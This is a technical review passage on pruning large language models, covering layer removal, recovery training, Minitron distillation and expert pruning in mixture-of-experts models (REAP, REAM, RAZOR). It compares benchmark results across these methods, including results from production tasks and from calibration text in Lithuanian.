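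The same layers stayed critical after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and training on another model's reasoning, so an engineer could find them once in a base model and keep them when pruning its descendants, though nobody in these studies tested that rule. Protecting them would also not be enough when removing many layers. Song and colleagues found several layers of Qwen3-8B, spread from layer 6 to layer 35, where removing just one reduced the model's GSM8K accuracy by more than half in the worst cases.

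A test of facts is thus a poor check on a layer-pruned model. It exercises the ability that depends least on any one layer.

### Small models used as agents

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, studied models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Developers use such models as agents, which must call software functions with the right arguments, return data in a fixed format and decline unsafe requests. The researchers used Block Influence scores to choose which layers to remove, then tested six abilities before any recovery training. The calibration data included examples of function calling, mathematics and refusal, so a lack of such examples does not explain the losses.

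The table gives retention in percent. Where two figures appear, the second is corrected for chance.

| Model | Layers removed | Structured output | Function calling | Following instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 6 | 0 | 43 | 7 | 75 / 39 | 76 / −5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 / 37 | 57 / 24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 21 | 5 | 33 | 6 | 77 / 29 | 87 / 68 |
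| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 49 | 4 | 66 | 2 | 85 / 64 | 72 / 9 |

The correction subtracts from both scores what a model would get without any ability:

corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right. OLMo answered 36% of the knowledge questions correctly before pruning and about 26% afterwards, so its margin over guessing fell from 11 points to about 1, and it kept only about 9% of its above-chance accuracy. Raw retention, the score after pruning divided by the score before, is 72%, which makes the damage look mild. Function calling and mathematics need no correction for chance because a model almost never gets those right by luck. Comparing raw retention therefore exaggerates how much better knowledge survives pruning than mathematics does, especially for weak models.

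The safety score is the average of the refusal rate on 100 unsafe prompts and the answer rate on 100 harmless ones. Chance is 50% because a model that answers every prompt scores 0% on the unsafe ones and 100% on the harmless ones. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% across the original models to 29–51% across the pruned ones.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of 27 phrases near the start, a method that agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 responses. They did not judge whether the other responses were harmful, so nonsense from a damaged model could count as a failure to refuse. They also had no random control.

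After recovery training, a model's average refusal score can stay almost the same even though the model refuses far fewer unsafe prompts. The score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts not refused. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, which gives 73%. One version retrained without safety data refused 50% and 6%, which gives 72%.

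### Planned and longer recovery training

Since some abilities suffer more than others, an engineer might spend more of the recovery budget on those. Dhoka and colleagues tested a planner that first does 21 short trial runs with different data, then divides a million training tokens among six kinds of example. It models the gain in each ability as

gain = a · (1 − e^(−x/τ))

where x is the number of useful training tokens, a is the most that training can restore, and τ sets how slowly the gain arrives.

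With the same million tokens, the planner raised retention in mathematics from 38% to 54% on Llama and from 21% to 29% on OLMo, compared with an equal split. It lowered it slightly on the other two models. However, the trial runs had used another 3.48 million tokens. When the researchers gave those tokens to the equal split as extra training, it matched or beat the planner everywhere:

| Mathematics retained (%) | Equal split, 1M | Planned, 1M plus trials | Equal split, 4.48M |
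|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 19 | 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 15 | 10 | 34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 21 | 29 | 37 |

The lead on SmolLM2 is the most secure, because it alone holds up when the statistical test allows for variation between training runs.

The planner does poorly because a slow recovery and a stalled one look similar in short runs. When x is much smaller than τ, the gain is roughly (a/τ) · x, so the trials mainly measure a/τ rather than a or τ separately. Suppose one ability can regain 20 points of retention with a τ of 200,000 tokens, and another can regain 100 points with a τ of 1 million. After 300,000 tokens, the length of the longest trials, they have regained about 16 and 26 points. If the original model solved half of the 60 questions the planner used for scoring, that difference is three questions. After 4 million tokens, the gains would be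 20 and 98 points.

On Qwen and SmolLM2, the planner wrongly predicted almost no further gain in mathematics and gave it 4 to 12% of the budget. On Llama, it made the opposite mistake and predicted a full recovery by 4.48 million tokens.

Function calling recovered much faster than mathematics. After a million tokens split equally, it had reached 54% of its original level on Qwen and 88 to 97% on the other three models. These figures are probably too high, because the recovery data closely resembled the tests. With longer training, function calling on SmolLM2 fell from 93% to 77%.

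Which weights the engineer trains can matter more than the data mixture. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) reports good multiple-choice results from removing the last layers and then training only the output head and the last few remaining layers. Dhoka and colleagues tried training the last three layers with the output head frozen. On Llama, this did about as well as making small adjustments to every layer, but on the other three models average retention was 5 to 18 points lower.

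### Mild cuts and other ways to choose

Light pruning does much less damage. Shrestha and colleagues compared Block Influence with removing the last layers regardless of their score, and with a greedy search that repeatedly drops the layer whose removal lowers accuracy on a benchmark the least. The table shows average retention on the four written tests after recovery training.

| Selection | Qwen, 2 of 28 | Qwen, 7 of 28 | Llama, 2 of 32 | Llama, 8 of 32 |
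|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Influence | 79.6 | 46.8 | 86.1 | 63.4 |
| Last layers | 90.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 36.6 |
| Greedy search | 85.6 | 52.4 | 84.8 | 55.2 |

The paper lists identical Block Influence results for two and three layers of Qwen, so the 79.6 may be a copying error. Even so, removing two layers can preserve 85 to 90% of written performance if the engineer picks the right method for the model. The gain in speed is also small. Models ran 8 to 13% faster with about a tenth of their layers removed, and about 30% faster with a quarter removed.

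Removing just a few layers is not always safe. Llama-3.2-1B lost all its function calling when two of its 16 layers were removed. Removing four of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers reduced function calling and mathematics scores to almost zero before recovery training. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that even minimal removal can destroy a model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning while knowledge test scores stay stable, and that a small amount of fine-tuning restores little of this ability.

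Removing the last layers is not a dependable substitute for using an importance score. Gromov and colleagues removed the layers just before the final one and, after recovery training, nearly matched the question-answering results of their similarity-based choice. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* reports that removing layers from the end was catastrophic without such training. Even with recovery training, removal can harm one kind of writing and largely spare another. Llama without its last two layers kept 87.1% of its GSM8K performance but only 3.7% of its XSum performance. Mistral was an exception. With a quarter of its layers removed, its writing scores were higher after last-layer removal (47.9%) than after Block Influence pruning (42.1%).

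Without further training, the effect of random removal varies widely with the layers chosen. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, three random choices of four layers gave Mistral perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7, where lower means better predictions. Recovery training evens out the differences at moderate cuts. Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers at random, by Block Influence or by their own accuracy-based score, then retrained the models. They scaled multiple-choice results so that 0 meant guessing and 100 a perfect score. With a quarter of the layers gone, random removal was competitive with Block Influence (59.6) and the accuracy-based score (60.5). With half gone, random removal reached 20.5, Block Influence 31.2 and the accuracy-based score 42.2.

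A better score can therefore help, especially when the cut is deep or no training follows. After a 25% cut without recovery training, LLaMA-3-8B scored 65.0% across eight multiple-choice tests with the accuracy-based score and 60.1% with Block Influence. The full model scored 70.0%. However, the accuracy-based score took 4.6 hours instead of nine minutes, and its calibration data came from the same eight benchmarks. When it was calibrated on web text, the pruned model scored only 50.2%. *SimDiff* (2026) keeps cosine similarity and adds two measures of how much a layer changes its input, one of which is sensitive to rare large corrections. It reports that LLaMA2-7B kept over 91% of its performance after the same cut.

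Goel, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization*, solved an optimisation problem to choose jointly which whole layers and parts of layers to remove. After a 25% cut to Llama-3.1-8B, their method kept 77.0% of average performance and Block Influence kept 57.5%. After recovery training, their method was at 87.3% and Block Influence at 88.5%. None of the 18 tasks required a worked solution or a program, so the results don't show whether mathematics and code recovered equally well.

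The best layers to remove also depend on whether the engineer repairs the model afterwards. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned models, covering every possible set of layer groups in four model families. They compared plain removal with a repair that replaces the missing layers with a linear map. Plain removal worked best when the removed layers were spread through the model, but with the repair it was better to remove one continuous block. Methods that ignored the repair when choosing layers missed the best repaired result by up to 189%.

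None of these comparisons tests the removal of random layers on written mathematics or code, so we don't know how much of the loss on those tasks is due to Block Influence. A good part of it must come from removing layers at all, since all three ways of choosing layers in the table above left Qwen and Llama with large losses when 25% of layers were removed.

### Minitron

The most thorough attempt at recovery comes from Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. They cut Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 16, then trained it on 94 billion tokens to reproduce the original model's predictions, a process called distillation. They chose the block of consecutive layers whose removal reduced accuracy least on Winogrande, a multiple-choice test of common sense. They did not use Block Influence because earlier work had found it worse than measuring the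 damage directly. Removing the block left accuracy on Winogrande at 59.5%, while removing 16 layers chosen one by one left it at 50%, which is chance.

They also made a model of the same size by pruning width, which keeps all 32 layers but makes each one narrower. The table shows accuracy in percent after distillation, and again after further training on mathematics, code and instructions.

| Test | Stage | Original | 16 layers | 32 narrower layers |
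|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | After distillation | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | After distillation | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| MMLU | After further training | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K | After further training | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval | After further training | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |

After distillation, the two small models were less than two points apart on MMLU but 24 points apart on GSM8K. Both had lost about the same number of parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, so the loss of depth seems to have hurt mathematics in particular. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) likewise advises pruning width instead of depth in models of up to 15 billion parameters.

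Shrestha and colleagues added their own recovery training to the distilled 16-layer model, but it reached only 23.9% on GSM8K and still failed at simple sums. Sreenivas and colleagues obtained 71.1%, so this limit was not permanent, at least for school mathematics. They used supervised training on mathematics and code, then on instructions, and two rounds of preference training, on top of the 94 billion tokens. Programming recovered much less, to 59% of the original model's HumanEval score.

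## Pruning experts by routing statistics

Removing a layer changes the computation for every token, while removing an expert directly affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to it. The router can send those tokens to another expert instead. Removing experts saves memory, and the full weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B take up 61 GB. Scoring experts also takes little extra computation, because the router already selects the experts for each token and sets how much weight each one gets.

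### Frequency, activation norm and REAP

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs Eᵢ(x) of the selected experts, each multiplied by its gate weight gᵢ(x), the router's rating of expert i for token x. Let Xᵢ be the calibration tokens that the router sends to expert i. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, define the common scores as follows:

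frequency = the number of tokens in Xᵢ

activation norm = the sum of ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over Xᵢ

REAP = the average of gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over Xᵢ

Suppose expert A serves 10,000 tokens and contributes 0.2 to each, while expert B serves 50 tokens and contributes 1.5 to each:

| Expert | Tokens | Gate weight | Output norm | Frequency | Activation norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
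| B | 50 | 0.3 | 5 | 50 | 250 | 1.5 |

If only one expert can stay, pruning by frequency or activation norm keeps A, and pruning by REAP keeps B. An expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero on all three criteria. Its REAP score is zero by default because there is nothing to average.

REAP divides by the number of tokens so that a specialist can outrank a busy expert that adds little. This protects rare inputs if the calibration data includes some of them. However, removing the busy expert causes a larger total disturbance. Over the calibration data, A contributes 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 and B contributes 75. In *PRIME*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for counting frequency because small errors in a busy expert add up over many tokens. Their method decides whether to keep, merge or delete each expert. With 44% of its experts gone, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 72.1% on two programming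 tests when they weighted experts by frequency and 65.6% when they did not.

However, frequency alone is a poor guide to which experts can be removed. Tseng and colleagues compared five scores under 54 conditions, and frequency came last in 43 of them, while REAP came last in 5. Removing one wrong expert can ruin a model. When Ali and colleagues removed the 832 least-used experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, half of the total, the model collapsed. One of the 832 was a "super expert", a rarely used expert that produces extremely large activations. When they kept it and removed the other 831, the model did about as well as one pruned with REAP.

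### The causal audit

All three scores are based on the assumption that statistics gathered over a whole text can identify the experts that matter. Engmann and colleagues tested this assumption in OLMoE (which runs 8 of 64 experts per token), Qwen1.5-MoE (4 of 60) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64). They examined four statistics: how often the router uses an expert, its activation norm, its average gate weight when active, and the standard deviation of its activation. They did this in five layers of each model, for a total of 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic.

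For each combination, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia articles and ranked the experts active at each position by the statistic. They set the highest-ranked expert's output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, then repeated this with the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the highest-ranked one should do more harm. They expressed the difference in harm as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across positions.

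No combination showed a reliable difference. The largest d was 0.222, for the standard deviation of activation in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE. It was significant on only one of the two tests, so the researchers treated it as noise.

They also ran a control that ranked experts by their gate weight on the token being tested. This gave a d of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, which the researchers take as proof that 200 positions were enough to detect a real effect. But like the result they dismissed, this one passed the first test and failed the second, where its p-value of 0.019 was above the corrected threshold of 0.01.

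The audit's tables also suggest a weak signal. Activation norm had a positive effect in 14 of its 15 combinations, with an average d of about 0.06, which is too small for any single test of 200 positions to detect. The audit therefore makes a strong effect unlikely in these models but does not rule out a weak one. It did not test REAP, which multiplies gate weight and output norm before averaging.

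In a second experiment, the researchers removed several of OLMoE's active experts at once, starting with those that had the highest gate weights. The table shows the effect of removing seven of the eight active experts at a single layer. The loss is in nats, so a rise of 0.083 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 8%.

| Layer | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|
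| 0 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.431 |

The median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats at every layer, so the damage falls on a minority of tokens. In the last layer, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats at the worst 5% of positions, which cuts the probability of the correct token to 7% of its former value or less. In the earlier layers, the cut-off for the worst 5% was as high as 0.7 nats, enough to halve that probability.

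Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning by these statistics works because almost any choice of expert to remove is harmless in the early and middle layers. They do not claim that deployed pruning fails. Their audit removes one expert at one position, whereas an engineer removes many experts from every layer and may retrain the model afterwards. All three models have many experts and use a small share of them per token, so the result may not hold for models with fewer experts.

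Their explanation can't account for large cuts. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, choosing them at random wiped out the model's accuracy on competition mathematics, but choosing them with REAP preserved nearly all of it. The two findings are compatible because the audit compares experts that the router has already chosen for the same token, whereas a pruning score compares all the experts in a layer and can succeed by finding those that the target text hardly uses.

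### Production tasks at Hostinger

In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested pruned models on five tasks from Hostinger, the web-hosting company that employs them both. Three required only short answers: saying whether a website description mentions colours or fonts, copying out a brand name, and assigning a product to a category. The other two required generating text, a short description of a domain name in one and a complete HTML template for a marketing email in the other. Each task had 2,000 test items in 17 to 35 languages.

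The researchers compared REAP with REAM, which merges experts instead of deleting them. They calibrated both on 5,666 conversations from the same products. The table shows average retention in percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a model of similar size.

| Model | Experts removed | REAP, short answers | REAP, generation | REAM, short answers | REAM, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
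| Qwen | 25% | 101.5 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen | 50% | 99.1 | 70.3 | 98.2 | 51.8 |
| Nemotron | 25% | 96.0 | 95.9 | 89.1 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron | 50% | 79.9 | 42.8 | 79.0 | 28.5 |

The 99.1% figure for Qwen somewhat overstates how much performance the pruned model retained. It is the average of 99.0% on website descriptions, 106.5% on brand names and 91.8% on product categories. Every item in the brand-name test contained a brand, and the pruned model beat the original because it less often answered that there was none. Without this task, average retention on short answers would be 95.4%.

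Most of the loss on email templates came from broken format. A template scored zero if it failed any of five checks, for example because the JSON (a structured data format) was invalid or the page was too wide for a phone. Otherwise it received a quality score of up to 100. The average score is therefore the share of templates that pass multiplied by the average quality of those that do:

original model: 0.887 × 79.2 = 70.2

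half the experts removed by REAP: 0.592 × 76.5 = 45.3

The pass rate fell by 0.295, which accounts for 23 of the 25 points lost when multiplied by the average of the two quality scores, 77.85. A user would see about the same quality in the templates that worked, but many more broken ones. Layouts too wide for a small screen rose from 10.0% of answers to 35.1%, and invalid JSON from 1.1% to 5.4%. Answers that hit the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000.

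The choice of checks can distort a comparison between the original and pruned models. Under Hostinger's original rules, Qwen scored 26.1 before pruning and 51.3 after REAP had removed a quarter of its experts. The original model often left out a required outer HTML tag, and the pruned one did so less often. Rasymas and Kvedaras relaxed that check and one other for their main results, which brought the two scores to 70.2 and 71.1.

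A specific error also became more common in domain descriptions. The prompt asked for a text beginning "This domain is" in the requested language. After REAP had removed half the experts, 17.0% of the answers that should not have been in English copied the English opening and then switched to the right language, up from 3.3% before pruning. The calibration text was at least 68% English, but the study could not separate the effect of this English share from other causes.

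The model's answers made up only 8.7% of the calibration tokens, so the scores mostly reflect which experts process prompts. That may help explain why writing declined more, though the researchers did not test this. They also compressed each model only once per setting and had no random control, so the results do not show how much of the loss came from REAP's choice of experts. The data is private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the study on it.

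### Why merging did worse

Merging is meant to preserve some of what each removed expert had learned. *REAM* (Jha, Hashemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) ranks experts by their REAP scores and keeps the highest-scoring ones as centres. From the highest-scoring centre to the lowest, each absorbs the remaining experts most similar to it until its group is full. REAM then matches the neurons of the experts in each group, averages their weights in proportion to their scores, and deletes the router's entries for all but the centre.

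In the Hostinger study, REAP did significantly better than REAM in 16 of 20 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. Qwen retained more of its generation performance when REAP removed half of its experts than when REAM removed a quarter. Because both methods start from the same scores, they keep almost the same experts, so the difference comes mainly from how they treat the rest.

Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that averaging damages experts that pruning would leave intact. Their version of the grouping rule shows how this could happen. When a quarter of a layer's 128 experts are removed, a group holds up to 16 experts, so the 32 surplus experts fit into the first three groups. Averaging therefore changes only three of the 96 surviving experts, but those three have the highest scores. The researchers expect that smaller groups might narrow the gap between averaging and pruning.

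An older kind of merging has a further problem. It leaves the router unchanged and gives the merged expert the sum of the original gate weights. *REAP the Experts* shows that this causes an error no choice of averaging can remove. Suppose two experts always output 1 and −1. On one token their gate weights are 0.4 and 0.1, and on another they are 0.1 and 0.4. Their joint contribution is 0.3 on the first token and −0.3 on the second. A merged expert gets the same total weight, 0.5, both times, so it contributes the same amount to each. The best it can do is to output 0, which is wrong by 0.3 on both. In general, the smallest possible squared error is the average of

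(gᵢ + gⱼ)² · (r − α)² · ‖Eᵢ − Eⱼ‖²

where r is the first expert's share of their joint gate weight on a given token and α is the fixed share it has in the merged expert. The error disappears only if the two experts are identical or the router always mixes them in the same proportion.

This argument shows that merging introduces error, but pruning can introduce about as much. In the example, deleting the second expert and leaving the first one's weights unchanged gives errors of 0.1 and 0.4, for an average squared error of 0.085, compared with 0.09 for merging. The argument also does not apply directly to REAM, which avoids summing gate weights.

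The two methods score similarly on academic benchmarks. Jha and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from the same Qwen model and averaged its scores on six tests with written answers. REAM scored 69.8 and REAP 68.6, against 70.9 for the full model. These are the best results from ten mixtures of calibration text. Across all ten, REAM averaged 63.8 and REAP 64.0. In *Beyond Global Routing Aggregation* (2026), the methods differed by less than one point on a small model that takes images as input. The larger gap at Hostinger may reflect strict format checks and long answers, but the study did not measure the effect of either one separately.

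### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

The split between short answers and generation at Hostinger resembles one that Ali and colleagues found on academic tests. After they replaced a quarter of the experts with average outputs, multiple-choice accuracy held up, but performance on mathematics and code collapsed.

Calibration explains part of this collapse. When Ali and colleagues calibrated on school mathematics problems instead of general web text, OLMoE scored 44.3% on GSM8K with half its experts removed, against 45.5% for the full model. The calibration text was not the only difference, because in this test the router sent tokens to the remaining experts instead of using average outputs. *REAP the Experts* reports that removing half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, reduced code generation performance by at most 2%.

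Engineers who rely on multiple-choice tests can even choose the wrong calibration data. Jha and colleagues pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B with REAP, using ten calibration mixtures of web text, mathematics and code. More web text was associated with higher multiple-choice scores and lower scores on written answers, and the two kinds of score had a correlation of −0.86 across the mixtures. A team that picked its mixture by multiple-choice accuracy would probably have chosen one of the worst for written answers. With no code in the mixture, scores on two programming tests fell almost to zero, although mathematics scores remained high.

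In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pruning experts with other ways to save memory. Their benchmark, MoE-XBench, covers ten models and seven kinds of task. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, pruning experts until the model was 19% smaller raised perplexity by 28.5%. Storing the weights at about four bits each made the model 70% smaller and raised perplexity by only 0.7%. If the only goal is to save memory, it is therefore usually better to reduce precision first.

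Their results also show uneven losses that the average hides. The pruned model kept 97.0% of its average score over the seven tasks. A second measure, the geometric mean of retention across tasks multiplied by the ratio of the lowest retention to the highest, was 88.9%. This implies that the worst-hit task kept roughly 8% less of its score than the best-preserved one.

### Gate weights after pruning

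When a pruned model performs badly, the cause can be partly how the remaining experts are weighted, not just which experts were removed. Suppose the router gives four experts weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and runs the top two. If an engineer removes the first, the second and third run instead. They can keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2, or the software can divide each by 0.6, the sum of the three remaining weights, to get 0.5 and 0.33.

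Ali and colleagues found that whether to rescale the router's weights for the selected experts to add up to one after pruning depends on how the router was trained. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained without rescaling, and adding it after pruning lowered their average accuracy on nine tests by 0.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the model and the share of experts removed. Granite and Moonlight were trained with rescaling, and with half their experts removed, they scored about two points higher when it was kept.

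Rescaling matters when comparing scores because it can change accuracy more than the choice of score does. When REAP removed half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts, accuracy was 56.6% with rescaling and 60.5% without, with the same experts removed. Switching between REAP and two other good scores changed accuracy by at most 2.0 points when everything else stayed fixed. Some pruning software also deletes the router's entries for the removed experts, so pruned versions of models like OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite cannot compute the original routing weights.

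### Scores for replaceability

REAP measures how much an expert contributes, but not whether the other experts could make the same contribution. In *RAZOR*, Song and Zheng (2026) use a small example to prove that gate weights and output sizes cannot identify which expert is least harmful to remove. In the example, three experts have equal gate weights, and each outputs a single number. The layer outputs the average of the three, or of the remaining two after one is removed.

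| Expert outputs | Layer output | Change without the first | Change without the second | Change without the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8, 3, −10 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 1.33 | 5.17 |

The sizes are the same in both rows, so REAP removes the second expert each time. Removing it is the best choice in the second row but the worst in the first, where the first expert's output is close to the average and the other experts can replace it.

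Song and Zheng instead measure how far an expert's output lies from the layer's whole output y. With gate weights that add up to one, removing expert i changes the output by

δᵢ = gᵢ / (1 − gᵢ) · ‖Eᵢ − y‖

In the first row, removing the first expert gives (1/3) / (2/3) · |8 − 7| = 0.5, as in the table. In practice, the router fills the gap with the next expert in its ranking, r, and the change becomes

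δᵢ = ‖gᵢ(Eᵢ − y) − gᵣ(Eᵣ − y)‖ / (1 − gᵢ + gᵣ)

If the replacement has the same output and the same weight, the change is zero, however large the removed expert's contribution was. RAZOR takes the root mean square of this change over the tokens routed to the expert. Squaring makes the tokens where removal causes the largest change count more.

The table shows average scores over nine tests, including competition mathematics, programming, instruction following and tool use. The activation norm here is averaged over tokens, not summed.

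| Score | GLM-4.7-Flash, 25% removed | GLM-4.7-Flash, 50% removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 25% removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 40.4 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 50.0 |
| Activation norm | 42.6 | 35.0 | 59.5 | 52.4 |
| REAP | 42.4 | 34.5 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| RAZOR | 44.5 | 40.1 | 62.1 | 58.7 |

The full models scored 44.8 and 61.6. With half the experts removed, RAZOR recovered slightly more than half of the points that REAP had lost. REAP's choice of experts therefore caused at least that much of the loss, since another selection of the same size avoided it. Results on individual benchmarks again differed from the averages. On competition mathematics, GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 31.7% to 0% when experts were pruned by frequency, to 23.3% with REAP and to 30.8% with RAZOR.

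RAZOR's formula is exact for one removal at one layer with the input held fixed. It does not cover the combined effect of removing many experts, or how changes in one layer affect the next. A pruned model with higher test scores can also still behave abnormally. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hit the limit on answer length more often after RAZOR removed half its experts.

An expert that is easy to imitate is not always safe to remove. Ali and colleagues fitted a small linear map to stand in for each missing expert. With half of OLMoE's experts removed, using these maps gave accuracy 3.45 points higher than using average outputs. When the researchers then removed the experts that such maps could reproduce best, the average over nine tests hardly changed, but accuracy on MMLU's general-knowledge questions fell by 2.6 to 4.3 points, to near chance.

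### Scores for interactions between experts

The method of Tseng and colleagues, higher-order expert pruning, scores sets of experts instead of single ones. For each pair, it computes

Fᵢⱼ = the average of gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that use both experts

When i and j are the same expert, F is that expert's average squared contribution, which ranks experts in almost the same order as REAP. The method then looks for the set of experts of the required size with the smallest total F, summed over every member and every pair, with each pair counted twice.

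Suppose an engineer must remove two of three experts, whose contributions are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 on every token they serve. The router always selects the first two together and never selects either with the third. REAP removes the first two because they have the lowest scores. The new method adds the squared contributions of the removed experts, plus a cross term for experts selected together. The total for the first two is 1.0 + 1.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 4.0. The total for the first and third is 1.0 + 1.44 = 2.44, so the new method removes those and keeps the second.

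The formula multiplies sizes, so F is never negative, and two experts whose outputs cancel each other look as if they reinforce each other. F also misses backups, because the router may never select an expert together with its backup. RAZOR covers the simplest such case by including the next expert in the router's ranking.

Tseng and colleagues tested three models at several pruning rates, using calibration data from coding tasks. Their method was the best of five in 39% of the 54 conditions and never trailed another method by more than 4.5 points. It helped most at high pruning rates. With half the experts removed, it beat REAP in every comparison on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. The margin averaged 2.8 points and reached 6.1. Its advantage was smaller on simple factual recall.

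## Pruning experts with calibration text in one language or domain

REAP rates an expert only on the calibration tokens the router sends it, and most calibration text is English. *REAP the Experts* showed that calibrating on general web text can ruin a model's ability to write code. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tested whether the language of the text matters as much as its subject.

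### The Lithuanian experiments

Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent Common Crawl archive, against 42.6% for English. The researchers used REAP to prune four models with 64 to 256 experts per layer: Qwen3-30B, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash. They removed 25% or 50% of the experts in every layer. The calibration text was English, Lithuanian or an equal mixture, and came from either Wikipedia or Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in several languages. These combinations gave 48 pruned models. Europarl has the same content in both languages, so comparing the models calibrated on it separates the effect of language from that of subject.

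The main test was Belebele, a set of 900 reading-comprehension questions available in both languages. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The models also translated 1,012 sentences in each direction.

Removing a quarter of the experts based on English calibration text lowered the models' comprehension accuracy by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. Qwen3-30B did worst when calibrated on English Europarl. Its accuracy fell by one point to 93.3% in English, but from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, slightly below chance.

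The table shows how much more performance fell in Lithuanian than in English, averaged over the four models and both text sources. The translation column compares translation into Lithuanian with translation into English, using chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale.

| Calibration | Experts removed | Extra loss in comprehension | Extra loss in translation |
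|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25% | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| English | 50% | 30.6 | 8.5 |
| Lithuanian | 25% | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Lithuanian | 50% | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Mixed | 25% | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 50% | 6.2 | −0.1 |

A small difference in the 50% rows can mean that the model failed in both languages. With half its experts removed, Gemma 4 scored at chance on the Lithuanian questions with all six calibration texts, and on the English questions with four of them.

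The study has no random control, but it removed the same number of experts with every calibration text, so the differences in results come from which experts were removed. Switching from English to Lithuanian text raised Lithuanian comprehension by an average of 25.5 points over both pruning levels. The gain was larger with Europarl (29.7 points) than with Wikipedia (21.3), so differences in subject do not explain it.

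With Lithuanian calibration, English comprehension was never significantly worse than with English calibration and was 2.5 points better on average, though prediction of English text was slightly worse. Lithuanian comprehension was 3.0 points lower with the mixture than with Lithuanian text alone.

Even with Lithuanian calibration text, Gemma 4 collapsed when half the experts were removed, and the other three models lost 6 to 15 points of Lithuanian comprehension. Some of that loss probably comes from removing so many experts, since it occurred with every calibration text.

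### How a few experts can matter so much

When a quarter of the experts are removed, calibrating with English text and with Lithuanian text keeps 90 to 94% of the same experts. Two random selections of that size would share 75%, so the overlap is less impressive than it sounds. In a layer with 128 experts, REAP removes 32, and switching between the two languages changes roughly six to ten of those.

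Before pruning, the router chose the disputed experts more often on Lithuanian text than on English text. The experts that English calibration removed had received 20.2% of its selections on Lithuanian text and 13.6% on English text. The experts that Lithuanian calibration removed had received 12.2% on Lithuanian text and 15.3% on English text.

Lithuanian and English text use similar experts in the middle layers, but the overlap is smaller in the first layers and smallest in the last. In the last layers, the eight experts used most for Lithuanian account for 55 to 72% of its expert selections, compared with 19 to 39% for English's top eight. Pruning with English calibration text removed an average of 0.9 to 2.9 of Lithuanian's top eight from each of these layers, depending on the model, while pruning with Lithuanian text removed at most 0.7.

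Suppose that the top eight experts in a layer share 64% of a language's selections equally. Removing two of them redirects 16% of the language's selections in that layer. If the eight share only 32%, removing two redirects 8%.

REAP can underrate such an expert because few English tokens reach it, and the router usually gives it a small weight for those that do, so its average contribution looks low.

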